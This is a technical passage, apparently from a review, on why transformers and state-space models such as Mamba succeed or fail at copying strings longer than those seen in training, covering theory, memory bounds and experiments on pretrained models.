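The same pattern held for other tasks. Models generalised to longer inputs on sorting and finding the majority symbol, which have C-RASP programs, but did badly on addition, which has none. Among 17 simple formal languages, the researchers found a C-RASP[pos] program for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. APE models generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. Agreement across this many tasks makes it unlikely that the theory fits copying by chance.

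The theorem itself has important limits:

- It concerns an idealised learner that fits every possible short input and then minimises complexity. Gradient descent sees only a sample of inputs and minimises a different quantity.
- It covers only APE and NoPE, and the positional part of the computation must work the same way wherever the input begins in the context.
- It multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length, which removes the attention dilution that an ordinary transformer suffers.
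- It does not prove that a task outside the class must fail at ordinary test lengths. For such tasks, the complexity of the chosen transformers has to grow with n, but each of them might still be correct at twice its training length. Huang and colleagues obtain a negative result only if the test length may be arbitrarily many times the training length.

The theorem does not cover RoPE or ALiBi, but in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, models with those encodings also failed to copy strings made from two symbols when the strings were longer than those in training. Models with 2D-RoPE succeeded in the same study, so the theory describes a limit on particular ways of using position, not on transformers in general.

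The Hard-ALiBi model's success on random strings of 1,000 letters is consistent with the theory, which is about copying every string correctly, not just nearly all random ones.

### Long runs and the problem of stopping

C-RASP can copy a run of a single letter, even though no string is more repetitive. The program only has to count the letters before and after the separator and stop when the counts are equal. Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP can recognise strings made of a run of a's, then b's, then c's, all of the same length, which takes the same kind of comparison. The copying program needs no positional tests, so even a NoPE transformer should succeed.

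Yet the NoPE models trained by Guo and colleagues failed on most long single-letter strings, even within the training range. Different assumptions may explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues assume that the model's internal vectors have infinite precision, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct at any length. Guo and colleagues assume that the model rounds every number, and prove that it then cannot keep an accurate count.

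The argument concerns the sum in the softmax denominator. Suppose the model adds the terms from left to right and rounds to p bits after each addition. When it keeps adding the same term, the rounded total stops changing after at most 2ᵖ steps, because p bits can represent only that many values. More repeated tokens then don't change the head's output. This happens in each layer in turn, so after roughly (number of layers) × 2ᵖ repeated tokens, plus the lengths of any local windows, another repeat doesn't change the model's prediction.

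If the model correctly writes the last letter of a very long run, it therefore predicts the same letter at the next step and keeps repeating it until the context is full. Making the model wider does not help. The theorem covers NoPE, Hard-ALiBi with short windows, and a version of ALiBi that builds up its penalty by repeated addition.

It is less clear that rounding causes the failures in practice. For six layers and 16-bit numbers, the theorem guarantees failure only beyond about 393,000 repeated tokens, while the longest training strings had 2,000 letters. Saturation can happen much earlier, since a running total of ones in the common bfloat16 format stops growing at 256, but real software often adds in higher precision and in a different order. RoPE, sinusoidal APE and the standard form of ALiBi also failed on long runs, although the theorem does not apply to them. Training may be part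 of the explanation, because only a tenth of the training strings repeated a single letter and the rest rewarded other methods.

### How long the training strings must be

Theorem 7 guarantees that some training length is sufficient but doesn't show how to calculate it. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived the first explicit bounds in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They ask what length is enough that if two Limit Transformers agree on all inputs up to that length, they also approximately agree on every longer input.

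The proof replaces each long string with a short one on which each model gives nearly the same output. If the two models agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one. Such a replacement exists when the output depends on statistics that a short string can reproduce, such as how often each token follows another. This kind of guarantee does not extend to copying arbitrary strings, because a shorter string with similar statistics has a different copy.

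For one-layer models with rounded attention, the sufficient training length grows polynomially with the alphabet size, the period of the position vectors, the range of local attention and the inverse of the permitted error. This holds once the inputs are long enough for attention to concentrate on the highest-scoring tokens. For two-layer models, which can perform induction, the bound on training length grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

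Izzo and colleagues apply the two-layer bound to a generalised induction task. The model has to output the frequencies of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last k tokens. A heuristic calculation gives a sufficient training length of

N ≈ (1/ε)^(c k²)

where ε is the permitted error and c is an unspecified constant. If c were 1 and the permitted error 0.1, this would be 10 tokens for k = 1, 10,000 for k = 2 and 10²⁵ for k = 5. Actual training seems to need far less, since the Hard-ALiBi model learned to match about five tokens from strings of at most 50. The bound is therefore more useful for its direction than for its size: longer keys call for longer training strings.

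Experiments with two-layer transformers on this task show the same trend. As the test sequences grew, the loss rose to a plateau. Longer training sequences lowered the plateau, while a larger vocabulary or a larger k raised it.

If the error rate per token levels off above zero, predictions of single tokens stop getting worse with length, but accuracy at copying whole strings keeps falling because each extra token adds another chance of error.

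### A few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) extends such bounds to any number of layers and also examines how many training strings a model needs. The transformers it studies round every number to one of a fixed, finite set of values and have no position encoding, though an extension adds attention heads with local windows.

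A transformer of this kind behaves like a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. The automaton has a special property: once it leaves a state, it never returns. Induction shows why. The model needs to know which pairs of tokens have occurred so far, and this list can only grow. (With local windows, the machine also keeps track of the last few tokens, which do change back and forth.)

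To compare a trained model with the correct one, Henry and colleagues build an automaton that detects any disagreement between them. The automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most C times. If the two models disagree at all, they must therefore disagree on some string of at most C tokens, so if they agree on all strings up to that length, they agree on longer ones too.

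Another reason these models cannot copy arbitrary strings is that they have a finite number of states, too few to distinguish all possible strings once the strings are long enough. A transformer stores a key and value for every token, but with fixed rounding and no position encoding, it can extract only a limited amount of information from them.

Real training uses random strings, and a random string of C tokens rarely passes through all the states. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 10, only about one string in 1,000 is guaranteed to do so at length 10, but more than half are at length 20. Doubling the length can therefore reduce the number of strings needed by a factor of over 500. Beyond length 20, making the strings longer helps much less, and adding more strings helps more than lengthening them.

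Henry and colleagues tested this on induction tasks with alphabets of five to eight symbols. At each position, the model had to list every token that had already followed the current token somewhere in the context. Tasks with larger alphabets required longer training strings and more of them, as one would expect, because the number of possible pairs of adjacent symbols rises from 25 to 64, while a string of 20 symbols can contain at most 19. For the seven-symbol task, they varied the length and number of training strings and tested on strings five times as long. When the training strings were longer, the model needed far fewer of them.

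The results cover only training runs that reached perfect accuracy on the training data, so they don't describe typical runs. The bounds also can't predict a training length for any real model because their constants are too large.

No general formula can give the required training length for all of C-RASP. Henry and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Yang, Bergsträßer and others that this length can grow faster with the size of the program than any computable function. Some tasks with a generalization guarantee may therefore need extremely long training strings. Induction is not known to be one of them, since a small circuit performs it and the bounds for simpler models cover it.

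These results suggest that training on longer random strings would teach a model to use a longer key when copying. Training on 1,000-letter strings would expose it to repeated five-letter sequences, which a five-letter key cannot tell apart and which 50-letter strings almost never contain. The model would still fail, but only at a greater length.

### Sparse dependence

The theories so far cover when a model will be right on every string. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) instead examines when it will be right on typical strings. It concludes that each predicted token should depend on a small number of earlier tokens, and that this number should not grow with the input.

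One of their examples is looking up the token that followed a particular n-gram. The answer depends on 2n + 1 tokens: the n tokens of the query, the n tokens that match it, and the token after the match. The rest of the input is background, and adding more of it does not change the task if n stays fixed.

Golowich and colleagues prove that a simplified model of an attention head generalises in length on tasks where each prediction depends on few earlier tokens, if those tokens lie within a limited distance of one another. Copying a longer string breaks this condition, because the tokens to be copied are farther back. In their experiments on several synthetic tasks, length generalisation improved steadily as the number of relevant tokens fell. They also report evidence that when language models handle longer contexts well, they base their predictions on a small number of past tokens.

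In copying, each output token equals exactly one source token, but the model has to find that token. If it does so by matching an n-gram, 2n + 1 tokens are relevant. Since n has to grow with the string, the task is then no longer sparse in the sense that the theory requires.

Position coupling avoids the growing key by giving corresponding tokens the same position number. When the task is to reverse a string, for example, the input tokens get the numbers 1 to L and the output tokens get L down to 1. For copying, both the source and the copy would run from 1 to L, so the model could use the numbers to find its place no matter how often symbols repeat. Golowich and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this technique removes the need for the relevant tokens to be close together.

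Position coupling works only if someone knows in advance which tokens correspond. Golowich and colleagues therefore train models to predict the position numbers along with the tokens, which extends the technique to tasks where the correspondence depends on the input.

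## Transformers and state-space models on the same copy tasks

A transformer can look back at every token in its context, whereas fixed-state models such as Mamba and the LSTM have only their state and cannot recover information it has lost. Testing both kinds of model on the same strings helps separate failures of memory from failures of learning.

### The memory bound

Jelassi and colleagues define a fixed-state model by a finite set of states and two rules. The update rule maps the current state and the next token to a new state, and the output rule maps the state to the next output token. This definition covers LSTMs, Mamba and linear attention, which has no softmax and can run with a fixed memory. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) add in *To Infinity and Beyond* that it also covers transformers whose heads all see only a fixed number of recent tokens. It excludes ordinary transformers,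 and hybrids of transformers and fixed-state models, because their memory grows with the input.

Suppose such a model has read a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D, followed by the separator. The limit on its accuracy follows in four steps:

1. The state after the separator fixes the first output token.
2. That state and that token fix the next state, which fixes the second output token, and so on. The state after the separator therefore fixes the entire output.
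3. A model with |S| states can produce at most |S| different outputs, and each output is the correct copy of only one string.
4. All Dᴸ possible strings are equally likely, so the model copies correctly with probability at most |S|/Dᴸ.

The error rate is therefore at least 1 − |S|/Dᴸ. This bound holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per update, so a larger network with the same state size has the same bound.

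Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state made of 1,000 32-bit numbers, which holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000), so the state has room for roughly 2,000 tokens. A random letter carries only 4.7 bits, so the same state has room for 6,807 letters. The bound allows perfect copying up to that length. Each additional letter then divides the best possible accuracy by 26, and at 6,810 letters it is at most 0.1%.

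Transformers avoid this limit by using more memory for longer inputs. Copying all but requires this, since the bound applies to any stored summary of the string. Jelassi and colleagues note that the memory their hand-built transformer needs is within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

Malach and colleagues extend the bound beyond copying to any task, such as addition or sorting, in which the number of likely answers grows without limit as the problems get larger. They define this number as the size of the smallest set of answers that covers a given share α of the probability. If it grows without limit, every fixed-state model has an error rate of at least 1 − α once the problems are large enough. Writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer doesn't help, because the reasoning also has to come from the state.

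### Copying within and beyond the training length

Jelassi and colleagues used a 24-layer Mamba with about as many parameters as their transformers, 160 million. Their LSTM had about 40 million, because larger ones were hard to train. In one experiment, the models trained on strings of up to 300 letters and were tested on copying strings of exactly 300, so the test measured how fast they learned, not how far they extrapolated. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba. The LSTM did not learn the task within the training budget, even by the more lenient measure of individual letters copied correctly.

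The gap was much smaller when strings had at most 30 letters. Mamba then needed about 10 times as many examples as the transformers. The LSTM could now learn the task, but it needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers.

The extrapolation experiment that compared the transformers' position encodings also tested Mamba and the LSTM. String-level accuracy for both fell to zero almost immediately past the training length of 50.

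String-level accuracy makes this collapse look more complete than it is, because a single wrong character makes the whole string count as wrong. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) used the same task in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* but measured accuracy per character. They trained a small version of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, on strings of 50 to 100 characters. On strings of 300, it got 27% of the characters right. Random guessing would get about 4% if the alphabet had 26 letters. A model that copied roughly the first 70 characters and guessed the rest would score about 27%, though the paper does not report where the errors fell.

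### Room to spare in the state

The experiment showed the sudden collapse that the memory bound predicts, but at a different length. The best Mamba model stored 32 numbers per channel. With Mamba's standard design, in which each layer doubles the model's width, it had 2,048 channels in each of 24 layers, so its state held about 1.6 million numbers. Even if each number reliably held only one bit, the state would have room for more than 330,000 random letters. At one bit per number, the LSTM's much smaller state of about 8,200 numbers still had room for about 1,700 letters.

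Theoretical capacity does not guarantee that a network can store that much in its state and read it back. The experiment with 300-letter strings gives more direct evidence for Mamba. After enough examples, a model of the same size learned to copy them, so its state could hold at least 300 letters in usable form. The model trained on 50 letters therefore failed just beyond 50 because of what it had learned, rather than because its state was too small. There is no such evidence for the LSTM, which never learned to copy the longer strings.

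Training on short strings doesn't push a model to learn anything more general. A state that can store only 50 letters accurately gets exactly the same loss on these strings as one that can store 1,000. The experimenters packed several strings into each 420-token training sequence, so Mamba's recurrence routinely ran for hundreds of steps, and the number of state updates was probably not the problem. But Mamba never had to store more than 50 letters at once. The transformers weren't trained on long copies either, but some of them learned to match content, which also works on longer strings, whereas a recurrent model must store each additional letter without damaging the others.

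### A key before or after the text

Jelassi and colleagues used two versions of a lookup task, which show how much a model's performance depends on what it has to remember. In the suffix-key version, the model reads a string, a separator and then an n-gram from the string, and must output the tokens that followed that n-gram. This is induction with a key of several tokens. In the prefix-key version, the n-gram comes before the string. They trained all the models on strings of at most 30 tokens.

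When the key came after the text, the transformers lost relatively little accuracy on strings of up to 100 tokens, while the fixed-state models did poorly outside the training range. When the key came before the text, the fixed-state models generalised perfectly, matching the Hard-ALiBi transformer and beating the NoPE and ALiBi ones. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that NoPE and ALiBi may make it harder to match n-grams over long distances, but they did not test this.

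When the key comes last, the state must contain enough information to answer any possible key. If no n-gram occurs twice in the string and the model would answer every key correctly, someone with only the state and the first n-gram could rebuild the whole string by repeatedly querying the model and appending each answer. So the state must contain nearly as much information as copying requires. When the key comes first, the model needs to keep only the key, the tokens it has found, and its progress through the match. None of these grows with the length of the text, and the same rule works on 30 tokens and on 30,000.

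The memory bound explains why no fixed-size state can solve the suffix version at every length, but not why the models fail so early, since 100 letters take only 470 bits. As in copying, they probably fail early because they learned to store only as much as the training strings required.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) introduces a task in which a model reads a sequence of random vectors, then a query vector that correlates with one of them, and must output the vector that came after the match. The match can be anywhere, and nothing marks it until the query arrives, so the task requires a large memory even though the answer is a single vector. Under similar training and inference budgets, transformers solved the task reliably, while state-space models and other designs without attention did substantially worse. Gonon and colleagues note that some models without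 attention can solve earlier recall benchmarks, so those benchmarks are weaker tests of this kind of retrieval. The paper compares architectures rather than training and test lengths.

### Pythia and Mamba as language models

The same difference appears in models pretrained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters with Mamba models of similar sizes. Both had trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and the Mamba models generally predicted the text slightly better.

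To test copying, the researchers took passages from C4, a collection of web text, and gave each model two copies of a passage followed by the first word of a third copy, which the model had to complete. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. When the researchers shuffled the words of the passages, both families did worse, but Mamba declined more, and even the largest Mamba copied no 300-token string correctly. On random letters, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia was almost perfect, and the smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba.

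Jelassi and colleagues attribute the effect of shuffling to compression, since ordinary text contains less information per word than shuffled text and so takes up less of Mamba's state. Another explanation is that a model that has lost part of a passage can often guess the next word from grammar and topic, which shuffling makes much harder. Under either explanation, Mamba would depend more on the text being predictable than would a model that can reread it.

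The phone-book test is a more practical version of the suffix-key task. The prompt contains a list of invented names and phone numbers, two worked examples, and a question about one randomly chosen name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba, which has almost seven times as many parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's accuracy fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. The SQuAD comparison used only 50 questions, and the models first saw a worked example about the same paragraph.

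These tests mostly measure how well the models use memory at lengths within their training window. Both families were trained with a context of 2,048 tokens, and three copies of a 300-token passage take up only about 900, so the tests don't show how either family copies sequences longer than that context. The results also show that pretraining on long documents did not by itself teach Mamba to copy reliably, even though Jelassi and colleagues estimate that the larger models' states had enough bits to store the text.

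### Mamba's million-token induction test

A result in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) seems to contradict all this. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on an induction task with sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on up to 1,048,576, about 4,000 times the training length. Mamba made no errors at any length, while none of the other models worked beyond twice the training length. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give about 6%.

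| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute positions | 100 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Transformer, RoPE | 100 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 5.5 | out of memory |
| Transformer, xPos | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 23.8 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

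(xPos is a variant of RoPE designed for extrapolation, and H3 is an earlier state-space model.)

The task requires the model to remember very little, even over a million tokens. The vocabulary has only 16 tokens, so in a random sequence of that length each would occur about 65,000 times, with many different followers. The question has a single right answer only if the cue is a special marker that occurs once before the end of the sequence, as in the earlier version of the task that Gu and Dao extended. The model can learn the marker in training. It then has to store the one token that follows the marker, which takes four bits, and ignore everything else until the marker returns. Gu and Dao likewise attribute Mamba's success to its ability to remember the relevant token selectively.

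This makes the test resemble the prefix-key lookup, although the cue's second occurrence comes at the end. The model can recognize the cue from the start of the text. In copying, the model must remember every token, and a 1,000-letter string takes 4,700 bits to store. The two results are therefore compatible, because Mamba extrapolated when the amount to remember stayed the same and failed when it grew.

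Holding one token for a million steps is still an achievement. In the simplest case, Gu and Dao show that Mamba's update reduces to

new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × input

where the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. A large g writes the token into the state, and a small g leaves the state almost unchanged. If irrelevant tokens produced a gate of 0.0001, the stored value would keep 97% of its strength over 256 steps but practically none over a million. A gate of 0.0000001 would preserve 90% even then. Training on 256 tokens hardly distinguishes between the two, so the model had to learn a much cleaner rule than its training data required.

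H3 also has a fixed-size state, but its recurrence cannot adjust to the current token in this way, and it failed at about the same lengths as the transformers. A small memory requirement is therefore not enough for extrapolation, because the model must also be able to preserve what it has stored.

The test is less informative about transformers because it did not include NoPE, ALiBi or Hard-ALiBi, the encodings that worked best on longer sequences in the copying experiment. Training settings may also matter, since Gu and Dao tried two learning rates and reported the better result for each model. Mamba learned the task with both rates but extrapolated better with the larger one.

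Their second synthetic task, selective copying, also keeps the amount of material to be copied constant. The model reads 4,096 tokens, of which 16 are data and the rest are noise, and must reproduce the data. Mamba scored 99.8%. This is copying in the ordinary sense, but 16 tokens from such a small vocabulary take at most 64 bits, and the test did not go beyond the training length. In the standard copying test, the distance between source and copy never changes, so a model without selection can solve it with a fixed delay. Selective copying prevents this by putting random gaps between the data tokens, as an earlier denoising task also did.

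### Starting Mamba closer to attention

If Mamba's state has room for longer strings, a better start to training might help it use that room. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, with training code from the original copying experiment. They start from the fact that the influence of an earlier token on a later one in a Mamba layer has the form

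influence of token j on token i = Cᵢ · (A for every step from j + 1 to i, multiplied together) · Bⱼ

Bⱼ acts like a key, Cᵢ like a query, and the factors A control how quickly a token's influence decays. If A were 0.98 at every step, a token 50 places back would keep 36% of its influence, one 100 places back 13%, and one 1,000 places back almost nothing. As A approaches 1, this decay disappears and the layer becomes linear attention.

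Trockman and colleagues found that Mamba models with the usual starting weights tended to use only recent tokens. They changed the starting values so that the state-transition parameter A was close to 1 and queries and keys corresponded, which makes related tokens easier to match. Training could then change these values freely. For Mamba, most of the benefit came from the change to A. Mamba-2 also benefited from the matching queries and keys and from a change to its short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens.

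Within a few hundred training steps, a four-layer Mamba with the new initialisation could copy strings twice the training length with reasonable accuracy. Mamba-2 generalised consistently to twice the training length, even with large vocabularies. With the new initialisation, Mamba-2 with a state of 32 numbers per channel did about as well as it did with 512 and the usual initialisation. Under the new initialisation, the length Mamba-2 could copy grew with the size of its state, but under the usual one it hardly grew at all.

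State size matters well before the memory bound applies, because reading from such a state is imprecise. A linear layer adds all the tokens together, each with its own key, and a query retrieves the token it matches along with traces of the others. If the keys were random directions in N dimensions, two of them would typically overlap by about 1/√N, so the total interference would grow with string length and shrink as N increased. This resembles attention dilution, but a linear layer has no softmax to suppress poor matches. Trained keys can do better than random ones, and a full Mamba layer copied somewhat better than plain linear attention in the same experiments.

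The new initialisation also raised the length that the models could learn directly. A two-layer Mamba-2 struggled with 1,000-token strings when it started from the usual weights, but could learn to copy about 4,000 tokens with the new initialisation. Pretraining had a similar effect. A pretrained 130-million-parameter Mamba language model fine-tuned on 50-character strings generalised well to longer ones. But it had seen sequences of more than 1,000 tokens in pretraining, so its advantage may not have come only from better starting weights. In a deeper pretrained Mamba, some layers already had the structure that the new initialisation imposes.

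These results strengthen the case that training caused the collapse just past 50 letters. But Trockman and colleagues write that Mamba still cannot generalise strongly to strings much longer than those it trained on. Twofold extrapolation is also well short of the Hard-ALiBi transformer's 20-fold.

### Training on the states that long inputs produce

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose a different cause, which they call the unexplored states hypothesis. A recurrent model normally starts each training sequence from a state of zeros, so training covers only the states that arise within the training length. On longer inputs, the state may reach values that the model wasn't trained on. In one of the published Mamba-2 models, trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

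The remedy changes the starting state used in training but not the architecture. In state passing, the model starts a training sequence from the final state of an unrelated one. A second method, truncated backpropagation through time, splits a long sequence into pieces and carries the state from each piece to the next without carrying gradients back. The two methods worked equally well on text. After 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, Mamba-2 models that had broken down past their training length predicted text stably up to 32,000 tokens. Starting from random noise worked badly in the larger models, which supports the idea that the starting states have to be realistic.

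A model can keep predicting text stably without a long memory, since recent words are usually enough, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested whether models could retrieve a five-digit number hidden in a long text. They fine-tuned the models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with starting states drawn to resemble real ones. A 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 then found the number with perfect accuracy in texts of 256,000 tokens.

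State passing improved copying much less. It raised the share of correct characters at 300 tokens from 27% to 47%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and at that rate the model would almost never reproduce a whole string. Copying requires the model to store all 300 tokens, whereas the hidden number, like the token in Mamba's induction test, is a small item that the model can recognise when it appears. Starting from an unrelated sequence's final state gives the model practice with unfamiliar states, which removes one obstacle to copying, but it does not teach the model to store three times as much new material.

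The same paper applies state passing to gated linear attention, another fixed-state design in which the model learns how fast to forget. State passing restored stable text prediction there too, but the paper reports no copying test for that architecture.

### Attention layers and external memory

A more direct remedy is to give the model access to the source again. Trockman and colleagues replaced one of the eight layers of a Mamba model with a single-head attention layer. After training on 50-character strings, this hybrid copied strings of both 50 and 100 characters perfectly. The head attended directly to the right place in the source, probably using position information from the Mamba layers before it.

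One attention layer is enough to avoid the memory bound, because it stores a key and a value for every token. A hybrid with one attention layer in eight stores far less than a full transformer, though its memory still grows with the input. The experiment extended the strings only twofold, which is too little to show whether the hybrid can copy much longer ones. If the attention head finds its place in the string by position, as the researchers suspect, it could fail at positions or distances not seen in training.

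Malach and colleagues leave the architecture unchanged and give the model external memory through a tool that lets it place pointers in the text, move them one token at a time, and read the token under them. They prove that with this tool and suitable training examples, a fixed-state learner can generalise to any length on any computable task of the kind their negative result covers. The model must be able to call the tool repeatedly, because after a single call it has to answer from its state again.

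The models learned from worked examples of long addition that included these tool calls. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Mamba and an LSTM added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Without the tool, or with only a single call, they showed little or no length generalisation. On multiplication by a one-digit number, Mamba trained on numbers of up to 10 digits was still perfect at 1,000 digits, whereas a Pythia transformer got 79% right at 20 digits and failed on longer numbers.

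The paper does not include a plain copy task, but the same tool would make one simple. The model could read the token under the pointer, output it, move the pointer right one place, and repeat until the separator. It would need to remember only one token and the current step of the routine at any moment, so copying would be a constant-memory task, like those on which Mamba already extrapolates. The transformers had difficulty in these experiments even though each step required only recent information. The record of tool calls kept growing, and the models had to work in contexts much longer than any in training.

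### State tracking, where recurrence helps

Tasks that need only a small running summary favour recurrent models. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, where "induction" refers to proof by mathematical induction, not to induction heads. The main task is to add a list of numbers modulo m, keeping only the remainder after division by m. For m = 2, the model must say whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, which takes one bit of memory however long the list is.

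The researchers looked for the smallest training set each architecture needed to learn the task. When the models saw only the final answer, a six-layer transformer learned just the easiest cases, with short lists and small m. Single-layer recurrent models learned much harder cases and needed far fewer examples. Training and test lists had the same range of lengths, so the architectures differed in learning rather than extrapolation.

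Recurrent models improved on one length by training on others, because each new number requires the same update. Transformers carried over little or nothing of what they learned from one length to another, and training on several lengths sometimes made them worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that models that carried over more between lengths also generalised better to new ones.

Which architecture did better depended on the format of the intermediate steps. A model can write each partial sum as soon as it reads the next number, or read the whole list first and then write the partial sums. Recurrent models did best with the first format. With the second, they struggled and no longer generalised to longer lists, though the arithmetic was the same. Writing the sums after reading the whole list requires the model to recall the numbers in order, which is almost the copy task. Transformers did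 much better with the second format. With m = 5 and lists of up to 20 numbers, they needed about 1,700 examples in that format and about 2 million in the first.

The same network extends to longer lists when it can discard each number after use and fails when it must keep them all, which is the clearest evidence that input length is not what limits a recurrent model. But a fixed-size state does not guarantee good state tracking. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite work that finds most existing state-space models unable to extend state tracking to longer inputs, and that attributes later successes to updates in which the current token controls how all parts of the state mix. Mamba's update keeps the parts separate, so it does not have every advantage of recurrence, even though its gate let it preserve one token for a million steps.

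## Pretrained language models asked to copy text exactly

Most models in the copying experiments were trained from scratch on a single task. A large language model has more layers and has been trained on a lot of text in which names, phrases and whole passages recur, so it might have learned a way to copy that small models don't learn. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether pretraining removes the limits that C-RASP[pos] predicts for transformers trained from scratch. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion), all of which use RoPE.

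### Retrieval and copying up to 50 tokens

In the retrieval tasks, the model reads a string and then a query token from it, and must output the token to the left or right of the query in the string. If the query occurs several times, the task specifies either the first or the last occurrence. For example, in the string c 8 r 5 r 5 r 3 r 6 r 0 with the query r, the first r has 8 on its left and 5 on its right, and the last r has 6 on its left and 0 on its right. In the copying tasks, the model must output the whole string, forwards or backwards, with or without repeated tokens.

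The C-RASP[pos] guarantee for longer inputs does not cover retrieval from the last of several occurrences or copying sequences with repeated tokens. It does cover retrieval from the first occurrence, because a head can mark first occurrences by checking whether each token has appeared before. The guarantee is the same in both directions, so the theory does not predict that a transformer will copy better forwards than backwards.

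The test strings had 10 to 50 letters and digits, separated by spaces so that each character was one token. The models received no further training, and each prompt contained a few worked examples. In the copying prompts, these examples were only five tokens long.

Forward copying was nearly perfect at every length, even when tokens repeated. The theory's guarantee does not cover repeated tokens, but strings this short barely test that limit. If the characters came evenly from the 62 letters and digits, a 50-character string would contain about 20 matching pairs of characters, so a match on one token would often be ambiguous. But only about one string in 200 would contain the same three-character sequence twice, so a model that matched three tokens could copy nearly all of the strings.

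Every model did better at copying forwards than backwards, and better at retrieving the token on the right than the one on the left. The gap remained when the prompt contained examples but no instructions, so the words "right" and "forward" cannot explain it. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on the backward tasks, but still not as well as on the forward ones.

The models did poorly at retrieval with a repeated query in both directions, even for the first occurrence, which a transformer can learn to find at any length. So C-RASP[pos] did not predict what these models could do from a prompt alone. Part of the difficulty may be explaining the task to the models. Retrieval accuracy varied widely between prompts and was highest when the prompt stated the rule in mathematical notation. The wording hardly affected copying.

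The forward advantage also appeared in a more practical task. The models received a list of 10 to 25 commits (saved changes to a software project), newest first. They had to list the commits in the same order to undo the changes, and in reverse order to apply them to another version of the project. The Llama models were almost perfect in the original order and less accurate in reverse. The Qwen models were left out because they scored 10% or less even on lists of five commits.

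### Errors in 500-token paragraphs

To test longer copies, Veitsman and colleagues generated 1,500 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text. They shuffled the words within sentences and repeated some words and sentences. Each paragraph had about 500 tokens, of which only about 70 were distinct, and the text had no meaning that could help a model choose between continuations.

They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. To locate errors, they aligned each output with its source using the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which finds the best pairing of two sequences and labels each place as a match, an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. They then looked at the last matching token before each stretch of errors. This identifies where the copy first went wrong, even if the model then inserted a long passage.

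In every model, that last correct token was almost always ambiguous. In one example, the source ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop, but the model continued after "magnam" with "velit neque" and another whole sentence. Earlier in the paragraph, "magnam" had been followed by "velit". An induction head would make this kind of error if it jumped to the wrong occurrence of a word and kept copying from there.

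With Llama's tokenizer, an average paragraph had 32 ambiguous and 40 unambiguous tokens, and the researchers consider it remarkable that only the ambiguous ones led to errors. The contrast is less striking than these figures suggest, because they count distinct tokens rather than positions in the text. A token that occurs once is always unambiguous, while an ambiguous token occurs at least twice. Even if each unambiguous token occurred three times on average, ambiguous tokens would fill about three quarters of a 500-token paragraph, so most errors would follow them even if errors occurred at random. Chance would not explain the near absence of errors after unambiguous tokens, which fits the induction account.

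The test also does not show how many tokens the models match, because it defines ambiguity by a single token. A more direct test would check how often the wrong continuation had followed the same token elsewhere in the paragraph. The paper gives an example of this but does not report how often it happens.

The analysis covers only outputs within 75% of the expected length, because the researchers wanted to study plausible copies whose errors a user might miss. It therefore leaves out the worst failures, which may begin differently. It also measures where errors began, not how many paragraphs the models copied perfectly.

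Length alone does not explain the errors, because even the smallest models made no mistakes when copying 500 passages of about 500 tokens from research papers. The papers were posted on arXiv in April 2025, too recent to be in the training data. The researchers used this test to check their prompts and chose ones that passed, so it is not an independent measure of how reliably the models copy. Real papers also repeat themselves less and make more sense than shuffled Lorem Ipsum, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

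### Fine-tuning on short strings

A pretrained model may do poorly on a prompt because of what it learned in pretraining rather than a limit of its architecture. To separate the two causes, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each task. GPT-2 is an older OpenAI model, here with 1.5 billion parameters, that uses absolute position vectors. Training inputs had up to 100 tokens, and test inputs had 101 to 200.

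For copying, the training length counts the string and its copy together, so the longest training strings had about 50 characters. If the test lengths are counted the same way, the test strings had about 50 to 100 characters. The researchers placed each training example at a random offset, as Huang and colleagues had done. GPT-2's original context window of 1,024 tokens is also much longer than the test inputs. Untrained position vectors are therefore unlikely to have caused any failure.

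The table compares the theory with both experiments.

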